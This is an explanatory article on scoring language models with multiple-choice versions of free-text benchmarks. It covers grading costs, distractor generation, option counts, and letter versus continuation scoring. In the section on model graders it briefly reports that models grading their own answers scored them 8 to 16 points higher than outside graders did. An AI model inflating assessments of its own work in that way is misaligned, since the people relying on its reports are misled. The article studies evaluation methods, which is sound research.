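# Scoring language models by multiple choice instead of free text: cost, accuracy and reliability in domain benchmarks

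## What does it mean to score free text as a choice among letters?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it, one short piece at a time. Researchers and developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with recorded answers, to compare these models. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it gets right. In generative evaluation, the model writes its answer freely, and a person or a program grades it. Classification evaluation here means an ordinary multiple-choice exam, in which the tester gives the model a handful of lettered answers and records which one it picks.

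A domain benchmark is a set of test questions from one specialist field, such as medicine or law. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran fourteen models on four medical benchmarks: MedQA-USMLE, which comes from the US medical licensing exam; MedMCQA, from Indian medical entrance exams; PubMedQA, where the model reads a study's abstract and answers a research question with yes, no or maybe; and MedBullets, a set of clinical cases for doctors preparing for board exams. All four came with fixed options. Other benchmarks begin as free text, and their makers must decide whether to convert them by writing options for every question and scoring the letter the model picks.

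### One question in two formats

Each entry in a benchmark is an item. Its stem is the question without any answer options, and its reference answer is the answer the benchmark records as correct. For example, one invented item has the stem "Which electrolyte disturbance can spironolactone cause?" and the reference answer "hyperkalaemia", an excess of potassium in the blood. Spironolactone is a diuretic that doctors prescribe for heart failure and high blood pressure. According to the FDA's label, *Aldactone spironolactone tablets, USP*, the drug blocks the hormone aldosterone in the kidney, so the body excretes more sodium and water and keeps its potassium.

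A model that sees only the stem may well write "hyperkalaemia". It may also write "high potassium", which means the same and which any doctor would accept. Or it may write "hyponatraemia", a shortage of sodium, which is also true. The manufacturer, Pfizer, lists low sodium, low magnesium and low calcium alongside high potassium among the drug's possible effects. But a grader who compares "hyponatraemia" with the reference answer will mark it wrong, because it isn't a paraphrase. The fault is in the stem, which asks for one disturbance when there are several.

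The question could instead offer four options: (A) hypokalaemia, (B) hyperkalaemia, (C) hypernatraemia, (D) hypercalcaemia. Of the three wrong options, or distractors, hypokalaemia (a shortage of potassium) is a safe choice because the FDA label names it as a condition that the drug treats. High sodium and high calcium are the opposites of two effects on the Pfizer list, though a careful editor would still look both up, since their absence from a list of warnings is weak evidence that the drug doesn't cause them. These options remove the ambiguity, and nobody has to decide whether "high potassium" counts as correct, because the model answers with a letter. If the editor had used hyponatraemia as a distractor, the ambiguity would have returned in a worse form, because the item would have two right answers and give credit for only one. Each distractor is therefore a factual claim that someone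 who knows the field has to vouch for.

The drawback of giving four options is that they include the word "hyperkalaemia". A model that would never have produced the word can still choose B by recognising the term, eliminating the other options, or guessing.

Loose stems like this one are common. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the options from two hard exam-style benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and had people check which questions still had a single definite answer. More than half did not. In a multiple-choice exam, the options help define the question by showing what kind of answer the examiner wants and how specific it should be.

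### Why free text is hard to grade

The cheapest way to grade free text is exact matching, in which a program gives credit only when the model's answer is identical to a reference answer. This works badly for models that write in sentences. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) put 301 factual questions to twelve systems in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 12.6% by exact matching and 71.4% when people judged the same answers. More than half of the mismatches were answers with the same meaning as the reference, such as a full sentence about Michael Jordan's return to the NBA in 1995 where the reference was "1995". Because exact matching penalises wordiness, it also lowers some models' scores much more than others. With worked examples in its prompt, InstructGPT ranked second from last of the twelve by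 exact matching and first by human judgement.

Those models are obsolete, but the weakness remains because it comes from the matching rule. Epstein (2026), in *AusClinBench*, tested 28 recent models on 142 questions about the rules that Australian clinicians must follow, such as which medicines the state subsidises. The scoring program rejected "the entire limb" because the answer key read entire_limb. On nine free-text items, Epstein examined 107 cases in which a model had failed both with and without being shown the governing rule. A program that ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles recovered 25 of them. Most of the rest paraphrased the key, and Epstein thinks only a human can judge paraphrases.

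But human graders are slow. Chandak and colleagues' graders used web search and calculators and spent more than a minute on the average response. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians graded five models' answers to 3,800 questions, which took some 53,000 ratings. At a minute each, those ratings would take close to 900 hours, and adding a sixth model would require more grading by physicians.

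Human judgement is the best standard available for free text, but it is noisy. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians graded, two physicians gave the same verdict about 84% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for. If p is the observed share of agreement and e is the share expected by chance, kappa is (p − e)/(1 − e), so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. For these physicians it averaged 0.612, which is moderate to substantial on the usual scale. Even on plain factual questions, the two annotators in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues disagreed on 13.6% of answers.

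The remaining option is to have another language model grade the answers. In the German study, the best of nine model graders agreed with the physicians' consensus (kappa 0.694) almost as closely as a single physician agreed with the other nine (0.709). But Philipp and colleagues also found that four of the five models that graded their own answers scored them 8 to 16 percentage points higher than outside models did. A tester can avoid most of this bias by choosing a grader that is not among the models being tested, as Nananukul and Kejriwal did, or by asking the grader only whether the answer means the same as the reference answer, a method called answer matching. Both approaches still require paying for and checking a second model.

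### Producing an answer and picking one out

Chandak and colleagues state the difference between the two tasks formally. Let Q be a question and A(Q) the set of all texts that answer it correctly. The model F receives Q and produces a response R = F(Q). Generative evaluation requires checking whether R is in A(Q).

For the spironolactone stem, A(Q) contains "hyperkalaemia" and "hyponatraemia", along with every other wording of each, such as "high potassium" and "raised serum potassium" for the first. Nobody can write down the whole set, so the benchmark stores one member, the reference answer a, and in practice the grader works from that. Exact matching checks whether R is identical to a, so "high potassium" fails. Matching by meaning checks whether R is equivalent to a, so "high potassium" passes, but "hyponatraemia" still fails even though it belongs to A(Q). Both checks are narrower than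 the question generative evaluation is supposed to settle, which is whether R is in A(Q). When the stem allows only one correct answer, matching by meaning loses nothing.

Classification evaluation avoids the problem by changing the model's input. The model receives Q, a correct answer a, and distractors w₁, …, wₙ from outside A(Q), and it gets credit only if it picks a. Exactly one of the K = n + 1 texts is correct, so a program can grade the choice without error. But the model now has to distinguish one member of A(Q) from n distractors instead of producing a member itself. It can do this using any feature that separates a from the distractors, even one that has nothing to do with Q.

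Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, treat writing an answer (generation) and picking one (validation) as separate skills. Validation is useful in itself, for instance when a model grades other models' answers or re-orders search results. But they argue that it can't stand in for generation, because language models are not consistent between the two.

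A model can fail with options and pass in free text, or the reverse. Choosing an answer is usually easier than producing one, but in *Rethinking Generative Large Language Model Evaluation for Semantic Comprehension*, Wei, Chen and Luo (2024) describe a model that correctly wrote 136 when asked to divide 1,224 by 9, yet chose 135 when offered both numbers. *ClinEdge* (2026), a benchmark of difficult real patient cases, has six cases in both formats. Across seven models, the verdict changed with the format in 16 of 42 comparisons. Ten verdicts changed from a fail with options to a pass in free text, and six went the other way. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain so many changes, because when Epstein ran one model twice under identical conditions, the two runs disagreed on only 2.8% of answers. Six of the ten free-text passes came from a single case about the cervical spine,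 and six cases are too few to show which format is harder overall. The comparison does support treating a pass in one format as weak evidence of a pass in the other, at least on hard cases like these.

### The guessing floor and the format gap

A model that picks at random among K options will be right 1/K of the time. This guessing floor is 25% with four options and 50% for a yes-or-no question. In free text it is practically zero, because a random string of words is almost never the correct answer.

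Guessing also raises scores that are above the chance floor. If a model knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among K options on the rest, its expected accuracy is k + (1 − k)/K, so a model that knows half of the material scores 62.5% with four options. Solving for k gives a corrected score, (accuracy − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), and Epstein reports a chance-adjusted score of this kind, calculated item by item. The weakest model on that benchmark falls from 51.5% to 45.6%, while the strongest stays at 92.7%. The strongest model should lose less, because a model that makes few mistakes has rarely had to guess. The correction assumes that guesses are blind. A model that can rule out two of the four options and guesses between the others scores higher than the formula predicts, and it is debatable whether that is luck or partial knowledge.

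The format gap is a model's accuracy with the options minus its accuracy on the same questions without them. In the example, the gap is 12.5 points, all of it from guessing. Real gaps can be far larger. The mean accuracy of the models Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fell from 82.3% to 50.9% without the options. The gap can also be negative on a single item, as it was for 1,224 divided by 9.

### Why makers of specialist tests convert all the same

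Few people in specialist fields can grade answers. One general practitioner wrote all the items that Epstein used. 28 models answered 142 questions twice, once with the governing rule and once without, which produced 7,952 answers. One person could hardly read those even once, and new models kept arriving, with six releases of the benchmark between July and October 2026. A model could have graded the answers, but Epstein decided against it because a model grader's own failures rarely get reported.

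Model developers have another reason to use multiple choice, since they test the same model repeatedly during training. In *From Understanding to Generation*, Hangya, Küch and Gold (2025) recast free-text tasks as multiple choice for this purpose and cut evaluation time by a factor of 35 on average. They propose the method as a quick way to track progress during training and state that it is not meant to replace free-text evaluation.

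*EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about patients' discharge summaries, gives "objective and scalable grading" as the advantage of multiple choice. The grading is objective in that any two people who grade the same letters will get the same score, but the answer key can still be wrong. One of Epstein's keys, on how long to continue preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, was based on a 2017 review that a later guideline had superseded. Until Epstein corrected it, the scoring program marked 19 models wrong for giving the current rule and 8 models right for giving the old one. That item was free text, but offering a list of options would not have corrected the key.

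Examiners made much the same trade-off when testing people a century ago. Frederick Kelly devised his Kansas Silent Reading Test in the mid-1910s to measure reading comprehension efficiently. The US Army adopted the multiple-choice format in 1917, and scoring machines later brought it into schools and college admissions. Chandak and colleagues report that Kelly came to regret some of this and warned that such tests reduce learning to a search for shortcuts. Balepur and colleagues describe later education research that found students who chose the right option but showed in free responses that they had not fully understood the question.

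Conversions for language models raise the same doubt. In September 2026 Epstein gave the nine troublesome free-text items fixed lists of options and ran every model on them again. The 107 double failures fell to 16, and every model's overall accuracy without the rule rose, by 0.3 to 4.8 points. Part of the rise must come from correct answers that had been marked wrong because of their wording, since the tidying program alone had found 25 of these. Part may come from models recognising answers they could not have produced. Epstein acknowledges that the two effects cannot be separated with these data. On one converted item, for example, the number of models answering correctly without the rule rose from zero to 27 out of 28, which either effect could explain.

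## How is a free-text benchmark turned into multiple choice?

Epstein converted nine items, few enough to handle by hand. A benchmark with thousands of items needs a procedure, and most published conversions follow roughly the same one. The converter first selects the items with a short, unique answer. Most of the effort then goes into collecting distractors and removing any that are also correct. Finally, the converter sets the number of options and the position of the correct answer, and people who know the subject review the items.

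### Which items can stay

*Med-R³* (2025), a paper on training models to look up medical sources as they reason, includes a checklist for converting multiple-choice questions to free text. A question qualifies if it makes sense without its options, has one best answer rather than a range or a vague value, and isn't phrased negatively, as in asking which diagnosis is least likely. The same checks suit free-text questions being converted to multiple choice.

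They are stricter than necessary, though. The spironolactone stem fails them, but an editor who knows its other right answers can still convert it by keeping those out of the distractors. A right answer is most likely to end up among the distractors when a benchmark accepts several answers and the converter uses only one. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) describes such a conversion of spoken web questions, in which the researchers used the first reference answer as the correct option and had a language model write the rest. Unless the model sees every accepted answer, it may offer one of them as a distractor.

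### Wrong answers from models, and numbers near the truth

The best-documented early conversion is of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems that models answer by writing out their working. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found that many failures had little to do with arithmetic: some models repeated themselves endlessly, some didn't mark their final answer in the expected way, and some wrote a program instead of solving the problem. A multiple-choice version would avoid these failures.

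The distractors for GSM-MC, the converted benchmark, come from running 60 openly available models on the original benchmark and keeping every readable but wrong answer, which gave more than ten per problem. GSM-MC has 1,319 test items and 7,468 training items. In one training item, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the question is how many she sold altogether. The correct option is 72, and the distractors are 64, 61 and 89. None of these is a mistake a teacher would expect, such as 24, the sales for May alone.

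A cheaper method is to draw distractors at random. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues sampled numbers between half and one and a half times the true answer, or within 20 of it when the answer was below 40. They built ten multiple-choice versions of GSM8K with these distractors and ten with models' own wrong answers, then compared models' scores on them with their free-text scores. The correlation averaged 0.705 with the sampled numbers and 0.859 with the models' own wrong answers. Sampling also fails when the answers are formulas.

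One weakness of this comparison is that the models that supplied the wrong answers also took the test. A model that had failed a question in free text might find its own mistake among the options and choose it again, which would bring its two scores closer together. This can't have happened every time, since each four-option item used only three distractors from a larger pool, but it may explain some of the difference between 0.859 and 0.705. A cleaner comparison would use models that had contributed nothing to the pool.

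### Borrowed answers and written ones

Hangya and colleagues compared two other sources of distractors. Their "random" distractors are the correct answers to other questions in the same benchmark. For a trivia question about the first European country to abolish capital punishment (the recorded answer is Norway), this method produced "Chicago Bears", "Ballet" and "6". For their "smart" distractors, they gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model five worked examples and had it write three wrong answers. For the same question, the model wrote Germany, Italy and Poland.

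Anyone who notices that the question is about a country can answer the version with random distractors. Yet across eight models at various stages of training, the random and smart versions tracked the free-text scores about equally well. Random distractors worked better for the models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters, and smart ones worked slightly better for those with about 7 billion. Hangya and colleagues suspect that weak models make large errors, so an irrelevant option can mislead them, while stronger models make small errors, so only a nearly correct option misleads them.

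The evidence for this split is weak, because only three of the eight models were in the small group, and among the larger ones the smart distractors raised none of the three correlation measures by more than 0.07. But if the explanation is right, tests of current models need plausible distractors, because even the largest model in the study was much smaller than they are.

Borrowing can also produce better options than "Ballet". In SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, several questions share one Wikipedia passage, so Hangya and colleagues took the distractors for each question from answers about the same passage. The results were still uneven. One question about what people can learn by examining their literature had the options "our history", "Lord Byron", "written records" and "corpse". A team that needs only these benchmarks can use the ready-made conversions that Fraunhofer IIS's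 *Cheaper AI Evaluation During Training* offers.

A model trained to write distractors writes better ones than a general model. In *D-GEN*, Byun and Choi (2025) trained a Llama model on nearly 100,000 existing multiple-choice questions and used it to replace the distractors in MMLU, a widely used four-option benchmark covering 57 subjects. The accuracy of the 21 models tested fell by about 5 points on average, and their ranking hardly changed. On seven other kinds of task, human raters preferred its distractors to those of the same model without the extra training, mainly because they were more relevant to the question and more tempting.

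### Distractors that are also right

The raters also scored how clearly wrong each distractor was, from 1 to 5. Maths scored 5.00 and commonsense reasoning only 3.76. In one commonsense item, the task is to name a plausible effect of a student forgetting to do her assignment. The recorded answer is that she made up an excuse, but the distractors include "She did not turn in her homework" and "She got in trouble", which are also good answers. These distractors pass Byun and Choi's automatic filter, which checks that the three distractors differ from one another and from the correct answer.

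In mathematics and programming, software can do more of the checking. When Zhang, Jiang and colleagues converted MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, they used the algebra program SymPy to remove distractors equivalent to the correct answer, such as 2/4 when the answer is 1/2. They also dropped questions whose recorded answer was missing or ambiguous. The result, MATH-MC, has 4,914 test items.

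No such program exists for medicine, so people converting benchmarks try to prevent the problem by instructing the writing model. The prompt in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes an instruction to avoid "parent or child sets of the correct answer". For example, if the answer is hyperkalaemia, "electrolyte disturbance" is a broader term that is also true, and "severe hyperkalaemia" is a narrower one that may be true.

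Even a model instructed to write wrong options may write some that are correct. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to raise the number of options per question from four to ten. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then looked for "wrong" options that were actually correct, and human experts reviewed the ones it flagged. The review identified 1,953 such options among the questions taken from MMLU and 293 among those from a website of science problems. After the experts deleted them, 83% of the questions still had ten options. The experts in this phase saw only the options Gemini had flagged, so any correct ones it missed probably stayed in.

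### An automatic converter for questions about images

Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, combined writing and checking in one system. Their AutoConverter handles questions about images and consists of several copies of GPT-4o, each with its own instructions. Five of them propose distractors, each imitating one kind of mistake:

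- misunderstanding a concept
- misreading the image
- reasoning badly
- mishandling data
- falling for a bias in the question

A reviewer criticises the proposals, the proposers revise them, and a selector picks the three hardest.

One geometry item shows a triangle inside a circle. One side of the triangle is a diameter, and the other two measure 8 and 15 inches. The correct answer is the radius, 8.5. AutoConverter's distractors are 23, from adding the two sides to get the diameter; 17, from confusing the diameter with the radius; and 9.5, from halving 17 incorrectly. A model that makes one of these errors will therefore produce an answer that is among the options.

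The second half of the system checks that the distractors are wrong. An evaluator compares them with the correct answer and scores the question from 1 to 5, where 5 means high confidence that only one option is right. If the score is below 4, a refiner rewrites the distractors, for up to three rounds.

Zhang, Su and colleagues tested AutoConverter's components on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images. Four models averaged 41.8% with the original human-written distractors, 46.0% with distractors from a single simple prompt and 40.7% with distractors from AutoConverter. Removing the refiner lowered accuracy further, to 37.8%, but it also lowered the average correctness score from 4.69 to 4.28, so the test became harder at least partly because more of its questions were faulty.

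Low accuracy is therefore weak evidence of good distractors. In *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025) search a map of medical concepts for associations that are relevant but false, and have a language model turn these into distractors. Accuracy fell on all six medical benchmarks they tried. Better distractors would lower accuracy, but so would debatable ones, and it takes a clinician to tell the two apart.

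A model assigns AutoConverter's correctness score, so six doctoral students checked 2,400 of the 9,450 questions converted from 20 datasets to build a benchmark called VMCBench. They read every question that scored below 5 but only 1,101 of the 8,151 that scored 5. They judged about half of the questions with a score of 1 or 2 to be correct, 84% of those with a 4 and 95% of those with a 5. At a 5% error rate, the 7,050 questions they did not read would contain about 350 faulty ones, or 4% of the final benchmark. Of all the errors the students found, 59% came from wrong answers in the original datasets, which conversion carries over.

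### How many options?

Adding options lowers the score expected from blind guessing, but it doesn't stop a model from rejecting absurd options and picking what is left. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (Guo, Ge and colleagues, 2026), which studies multiple-choice questions as training material, gives a formula for this effect. A model whose reasoning is flawed still picks the right option with probability (1 − λ)s + λ/n, where n is the number of options, λ is the weight of blind guessing, and s is the model's tendency to favour the right option anyway. Weak distractors make s high.

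If λ is 0.3 and s is 0.6, the model is right 49.5% of the time with four options and 45% with ten. If the editor keeps four options but finds distractors that lower s to 0.3, the model is right 28.5% of the time. How much better distractors actually help depends on λ and s, which nobody knows in advance, but a team can measure how tempting a distractor is. Guo and colleagues do this by running a model on the question many times and calculating what share of its wrong answers falls on each option.

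Exam designers expect each distractor to attract at least a small share of test-takers, often put at around 5%, except on very easy questions, according to *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (Song and Park, 2026). *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for language models, calling a distractor informative if it is the most likely choice for models at some level of ability. Across 189 models and 14 benchmarks, knowing which wrong option a model favoured roughly doubled the information each question gave about its ability, though a distractor that no model picks adds nothing to this gain.

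Evidence on how many options to use is mixed. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tried every number from two to eight on GSM8K and found a strong correlation with free-text scores each time. They settled on four, partly because it is the usual number. With two options, a model's bias towards one letter strongly affected which questions it got right, and this effect faded as options were added. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), going from 5 to 11 options did not significantly change GPT-4o's accuracy on maths problems but changed every model's accuracy on bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles. Medical tests have moved towards more options, and *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks, includes two with about ten per question.

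*Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) raised the number of options to one hundred. Models had to find the one misspelt or wrongly spaced sentence in a list of Korean sentences. On the harder version of the task, Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 98.8% with four options to 85.7% with a hundred, and HyperCLOVA X Think's fell from 92.6% to 21.2%. The lower chance of guessing correctly explains little of HyperCLOVA X Think's fall, since its score corrected for guessing dropped from 90.1% to 20.4%.

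A short list of options can hide large differences between models. Lee and Son could easily fill a list of 100, because any correctly spelt sentence serves as a distractor and three spell-checkers had to agree on every sentence. But a medical item with 100 options would need 99 plausible but wrong answers, and an expert to confirm each one.

### Placing the answer and reviewing the items

The correct answer should appear equally often under each letter, so that a model that tends to pick one letter gains no overall advantage. Hangya and colleagues' prompt has the writing model list the correct answer first, so anyone who reuses it for a lettered test has to shuffle the options. Byun and Choi assigned positions at random but kept the original benchmark's share of As, Bs, Cs and Ds, which makes the old and new versions easier to compare. A second shuffle is an easy way to check whether the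 order of the options affects scores. When Zhang, Su and colleagues reshuffled VMCBench twice, none of the six models' scores changed by more than half a point.

Expert review is the last and most expensive step, so teams look for ways to choose which items experts should review. Song and Park replace all the distractors with names of cities. A question about a drug's side effects then has only one sensible option, so if several models still get it wrong, the item may be flawed. This method can expose a faulty stem or a wrong answer key, but a converted benchmark needs a separate check for distractors that are also true, because the method removes the original distractors.

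Relying on a model alone to review distractors is risky. When Byun and Choi used GPT-4o to rate distractors, it gave 123 of 700 examples a low score. In 32 of these, it marked the distractors down for being incorrect, although distractors are supposed to be incorrect.

### When conversion changes the task

Converting a benchmark to multiple choice can change the skill it tests. HumanEval and MBPP test whether a model can write a short program from a description. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues decided that listing several whole programs as options would make the questions far too long, so their conversion, PythonIO, gives the model a finished program and an input and has it choose the output. They took the inputs and correct outputs from the benchmarks' own tests, collected wrong outputs from several models, and kept only the wrong outputs that Python could read as valid values. PythonIO has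 1,684 test items with indisputable answers. But it tests tracing a program rather than writing one, and the researchers state that its scores are not directly comparable with those on the original benchmarks.

Hangya and colleagues kept closer to the original by pairing each correct program with a version containing a bug. One item needs a function that counts the distinct characters in a string, ignoring case. The correct line is `len(set(string.lower()))` and the faulty one is `set(len(string.lower()))`. The faulty line would crash because `len` returns a single number, which Python can't turn into a set. A model can reject it without knowing what the function is for, and with only two options, a model that guessed would be right half the time.

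Converting a maths problem to multiple choice can change the task, even when the problem has a unique answer. One of Byun and Choi's items is to solve −22q − q = −14375 + 13455, with the options 10, 25, 35 and 40. A model given the options can try each number until one fits, instead of solving the equation as it would have to in free text.

Translation and summarising are poorly suited to multiple choice because they have many good answers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues limit their method to short, unique answers for this reason. Byun and Choi tried these tasks, and their examples show the problems. In one, the German translation marked correct for a sentence about the BBC Music Awards adds that the awards began the previous year, which the English does not mention. In another task, the model has to choose a subject line for an email, and some of the recorded answers are as vague as "Huh?".

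A treatment plan raises the same difficulty, because two doctors can write different plans for one patient and both be right. An editor could break the plan into narrow questions, such as which drug to give first or when to repeat a blood test. Each might have a single answer, but together they would not test whether a model can write a plan without being told what it should contain.

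## How is the model's choice read off and scored?

A converted item has a stem, a few options and one correct letter. Testers can read the model's choice from its token probabilities or from its finished text. At each step, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), and the software running it picks one and moves on to the next. Letter scoring compares the probabilities of the option letters, and continuation scoring compares those of the options' full texts. To use the finished text, testers have the model write a letter, either straight away or after reasoning about the question, and extract it from the output.

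### Letter scoring

The prompt contains the stem and the lettered options and ends with "Answer:". The tester runs the model once, without letting it write anything, and takes the letter most likely to come next:

choice = the letter c in {A, B, C, D} with the largest P(c | stem, options, "Answer:")

Suppose that after the spironolactone question, a model assigns a probability of 0.30 to B, 0.10 to A, and 0.05 each to C and D. The tester takes B, the most probable letter, as the model's choice and marks it correct. The tester ignores the other half of the probability, which is on tokens such as "The" or "Sure". Every question therefore yields a letter, even when the model would have started its answer with something else.

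The tester also has to look up the right token. Many vocabularies have one token for a letter on its own and another for the same letter with a space before it. In Llama 3, "A" is token 32 and " A" is token 362. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the most popular script for such tests looks up token 32, although 362 is among the model's most likely tokens after a multiple-choice question.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) tested 15 models by reading the answer letter with and without the space before it. Including the space raised every model's accuracy on MMLU by at most 2.5 points, which was enough to change the leader. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% without the space but trailed it by 82.6% to 83.2% with it. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short scene, Qwen 2.5 72B gained over 11%. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024),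 a proposed standard for testing models, puts a space before each letter in the list of options so that the letter is the same token there and in the answer.

### Continuation scoring

In continuation scoring the model never sees the list of options. The tester appends each option to the stem in turn and adds up the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities:

score(option) = Σ log P(token | stem, earlier tokens of the option)

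The model's choice is the option with the highest score, which is the sum of the log probabilities of the option's tokens. Since the logarithm of a probability is never above zero, each extra token tends to lower the sum, which puts long options at a disadvantage.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a question asks "What causes scurvy?" and two of its options are "Smoking" and "Lack of vitamin C". "Smoking" is one token and scores −2.0, while "Lack of vitamin C" is four tokens and scores −4.0 in total. Smoking has the higher total, so it counts as the model's choice. If the tester divides each score by the number of tokens, smoking stays at −2.0 and lack of vitamin C rises to −1.0, so the same probabilities give the right answer.

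*Beyond Metrics* (2024) points out that dividing by tokens makes the score depend on how a model's vocabulary splits the text. If another model gave each option the same total as before but split "smoking" into two tokens, the mean for smoking would also be −1.0 and the options would tie. Dividing by the number of characters avoids this. Smoking then scores −2.0/7, or −0.29, and lack of vitamin C scores −4.0/17, or −0.24, so lack of vitamin C wins by a much narrower margin.

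Another correction subtracts the score the option gets when the prompt is just "Answer:", with no question. It is known as PMI, for pointwise mutual information:

PMI score = log P(option | stem) − log P(option | "Answer:")

Suppose "smoking" scores −3.0 without the question and −2.0 with it, while "lack of vitamin C" scores −12.0 without it and −4.0 with it. The question has raised smoking by 1.0 and lack of vitamin C by 8.0. Ranking the answers by this increase, called pointwise mutual information (PMI), stops a model from choosing a phrase merely because it is common. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) recommends a version of PMI for a related reason. A model spreads the probability of a correct answer over "lack of vitamin C", "vitamin C deficiency" and other wordings, but only the probability of the listed wording is counted.

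No correction is best on every benchmark. Gu and colleagues compared four rules on ten benchmarks, using 15 base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions). Dividing by the number of characters gave all 15 models their highest accuracy on HellaSwag, while PMI did so on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions. They therefore fixed a rule for each benchmark. A team with a newly converted benchmark has no such precedent and should choose its rule before comparing models. No rule works for an option like "none of the above", which is meaningless when the model can't see the other options.

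### Tasks that suit letters and tasks that suit continuations

In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models on eight benchmarks, using both kinds of scoring and no worked examples. They divided continuation scores by the number of tokens. The table gives the models' mean accuracy.

| Benchmark | Task | Letter scoring | Continuation scoring |
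|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science questions | 89.1% | 62.6% |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science questions | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU | Academic and professional questions | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| OpenBookQA | Science facts plus reasoning | 73.5% | 43.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions about everyday things | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | Continuing a short scene | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | Completing a practical task | 60.3% | 78.0% |
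| WinoGrande | Filling a blank in a sentence | 58.1% | 65.6% |

Using the less suitable method lowers scores by 7 to 37 points. On HellaSwag, models scored by letter do only nine points better than random guessing. Lee and colleagues suggest that questions such as "Which of the following...?" need the options in view, whereas language models learn to continue passages in training. Exam questions in medicine and law look much more like MMLU than like HellaSwag, so letter scoring is probably the better fit for most domain benchmarks.

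However, some of the drop may come from the choice of correction. On ARC-Challenge, Gu and colleagues found that dividing by the number of tokens was not the best option for any of their 15 models. Worked examples in the prompt also narrow the gap, but even with ten, the less suitable method often scored lower.

Lee and colleagues then trained a small classifier to choose the scoring method for each question. Compared with using the better method throughout, the classifier raised mean accuracy by 5.7 points on HellaSwag and 7.4 on PIQA, but lowered it by 1.2 on MMLU. The gains are hard to trust because the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer, so it could learn to use letter scoring whenever the correct letter is one the model tends to pick. On WinoGrande, where guessing between the two options would give 50%, the smallest Qwen model's accuracy rose from 52.9% to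 81.2%.

How well each scoring method works also depends on the model's size. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for the setups that best track a model's progress in training, with scores that rise steadily, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. For 26 models with 2 billion parameters, continuation scoring won 76% of its comparisons with other formats and letter scoring won 20%. For three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the figures were 61% and 38%. Three models are a small sample, but a possible explanation is that small models have not learned how lettered options work.

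Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, moved further from the exam format by rewriting each question and option as a statement. They recorded which statement the model assigned the highest probability. The spironolactone item would become "Spironolactone can cause hyperkalaemia" and three false alternatives. Across 95 models with 0.1 to 104 billion parameters, accuracy on the statements changed little with size, while accuracy on prompted answers rose sharply. The advantage of a large model over a small one therefore depends heavily on whether a tester ranks statements or prompts for answers.

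### When the likeliest letter is not the one the model writes

A model trained for conversation may open with "Sure" or decline to answer, and the letter it eventually writes can differ from the one that letter scoring picked. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared letter scoring with written answers on MMLU for six models. The two methods disagreed on 51.4% of questions for the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which scored 34.9% by letter scoring and 41.0% by its written answers. For three Mistral models, the methods disagreed on 9% to 15% of questions, and accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. On opinion questions, disagreement reached 66.2% for the small Llama model, partly because it often refused to answer.

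An example in the prompt can make this worse. When Wang and colleagues showed the largest Llama 2 model a made-up question with "Answer: C" beneath it, letter scoring gave C about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

The problem persists in newer models. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters on 1,000 MMLU questions. The model scored 77.2% when it wrote its answers and 75.8% with letter scoring on a plain prompt containing five worked examples. With letter scoring on a prompt in chat format, which adds markers around the user's message and the model's reply, it scored 21.1%, less than guessing would get, evidently because the program was reading a position where the letter was not due. The gap between written answers and letter scoring in chat format was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6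 for a Mistral model, so no single correction would work for every model.

Scoring by letter probabilities can also give a model a higher score than its generated text would. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by log-probability and 45.7% from generated text, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% and 85.9%. These are extreme cases; the median gap across eight models was 2.8 points. Reading a few dozen outputs before a full run would expose gaps this large.

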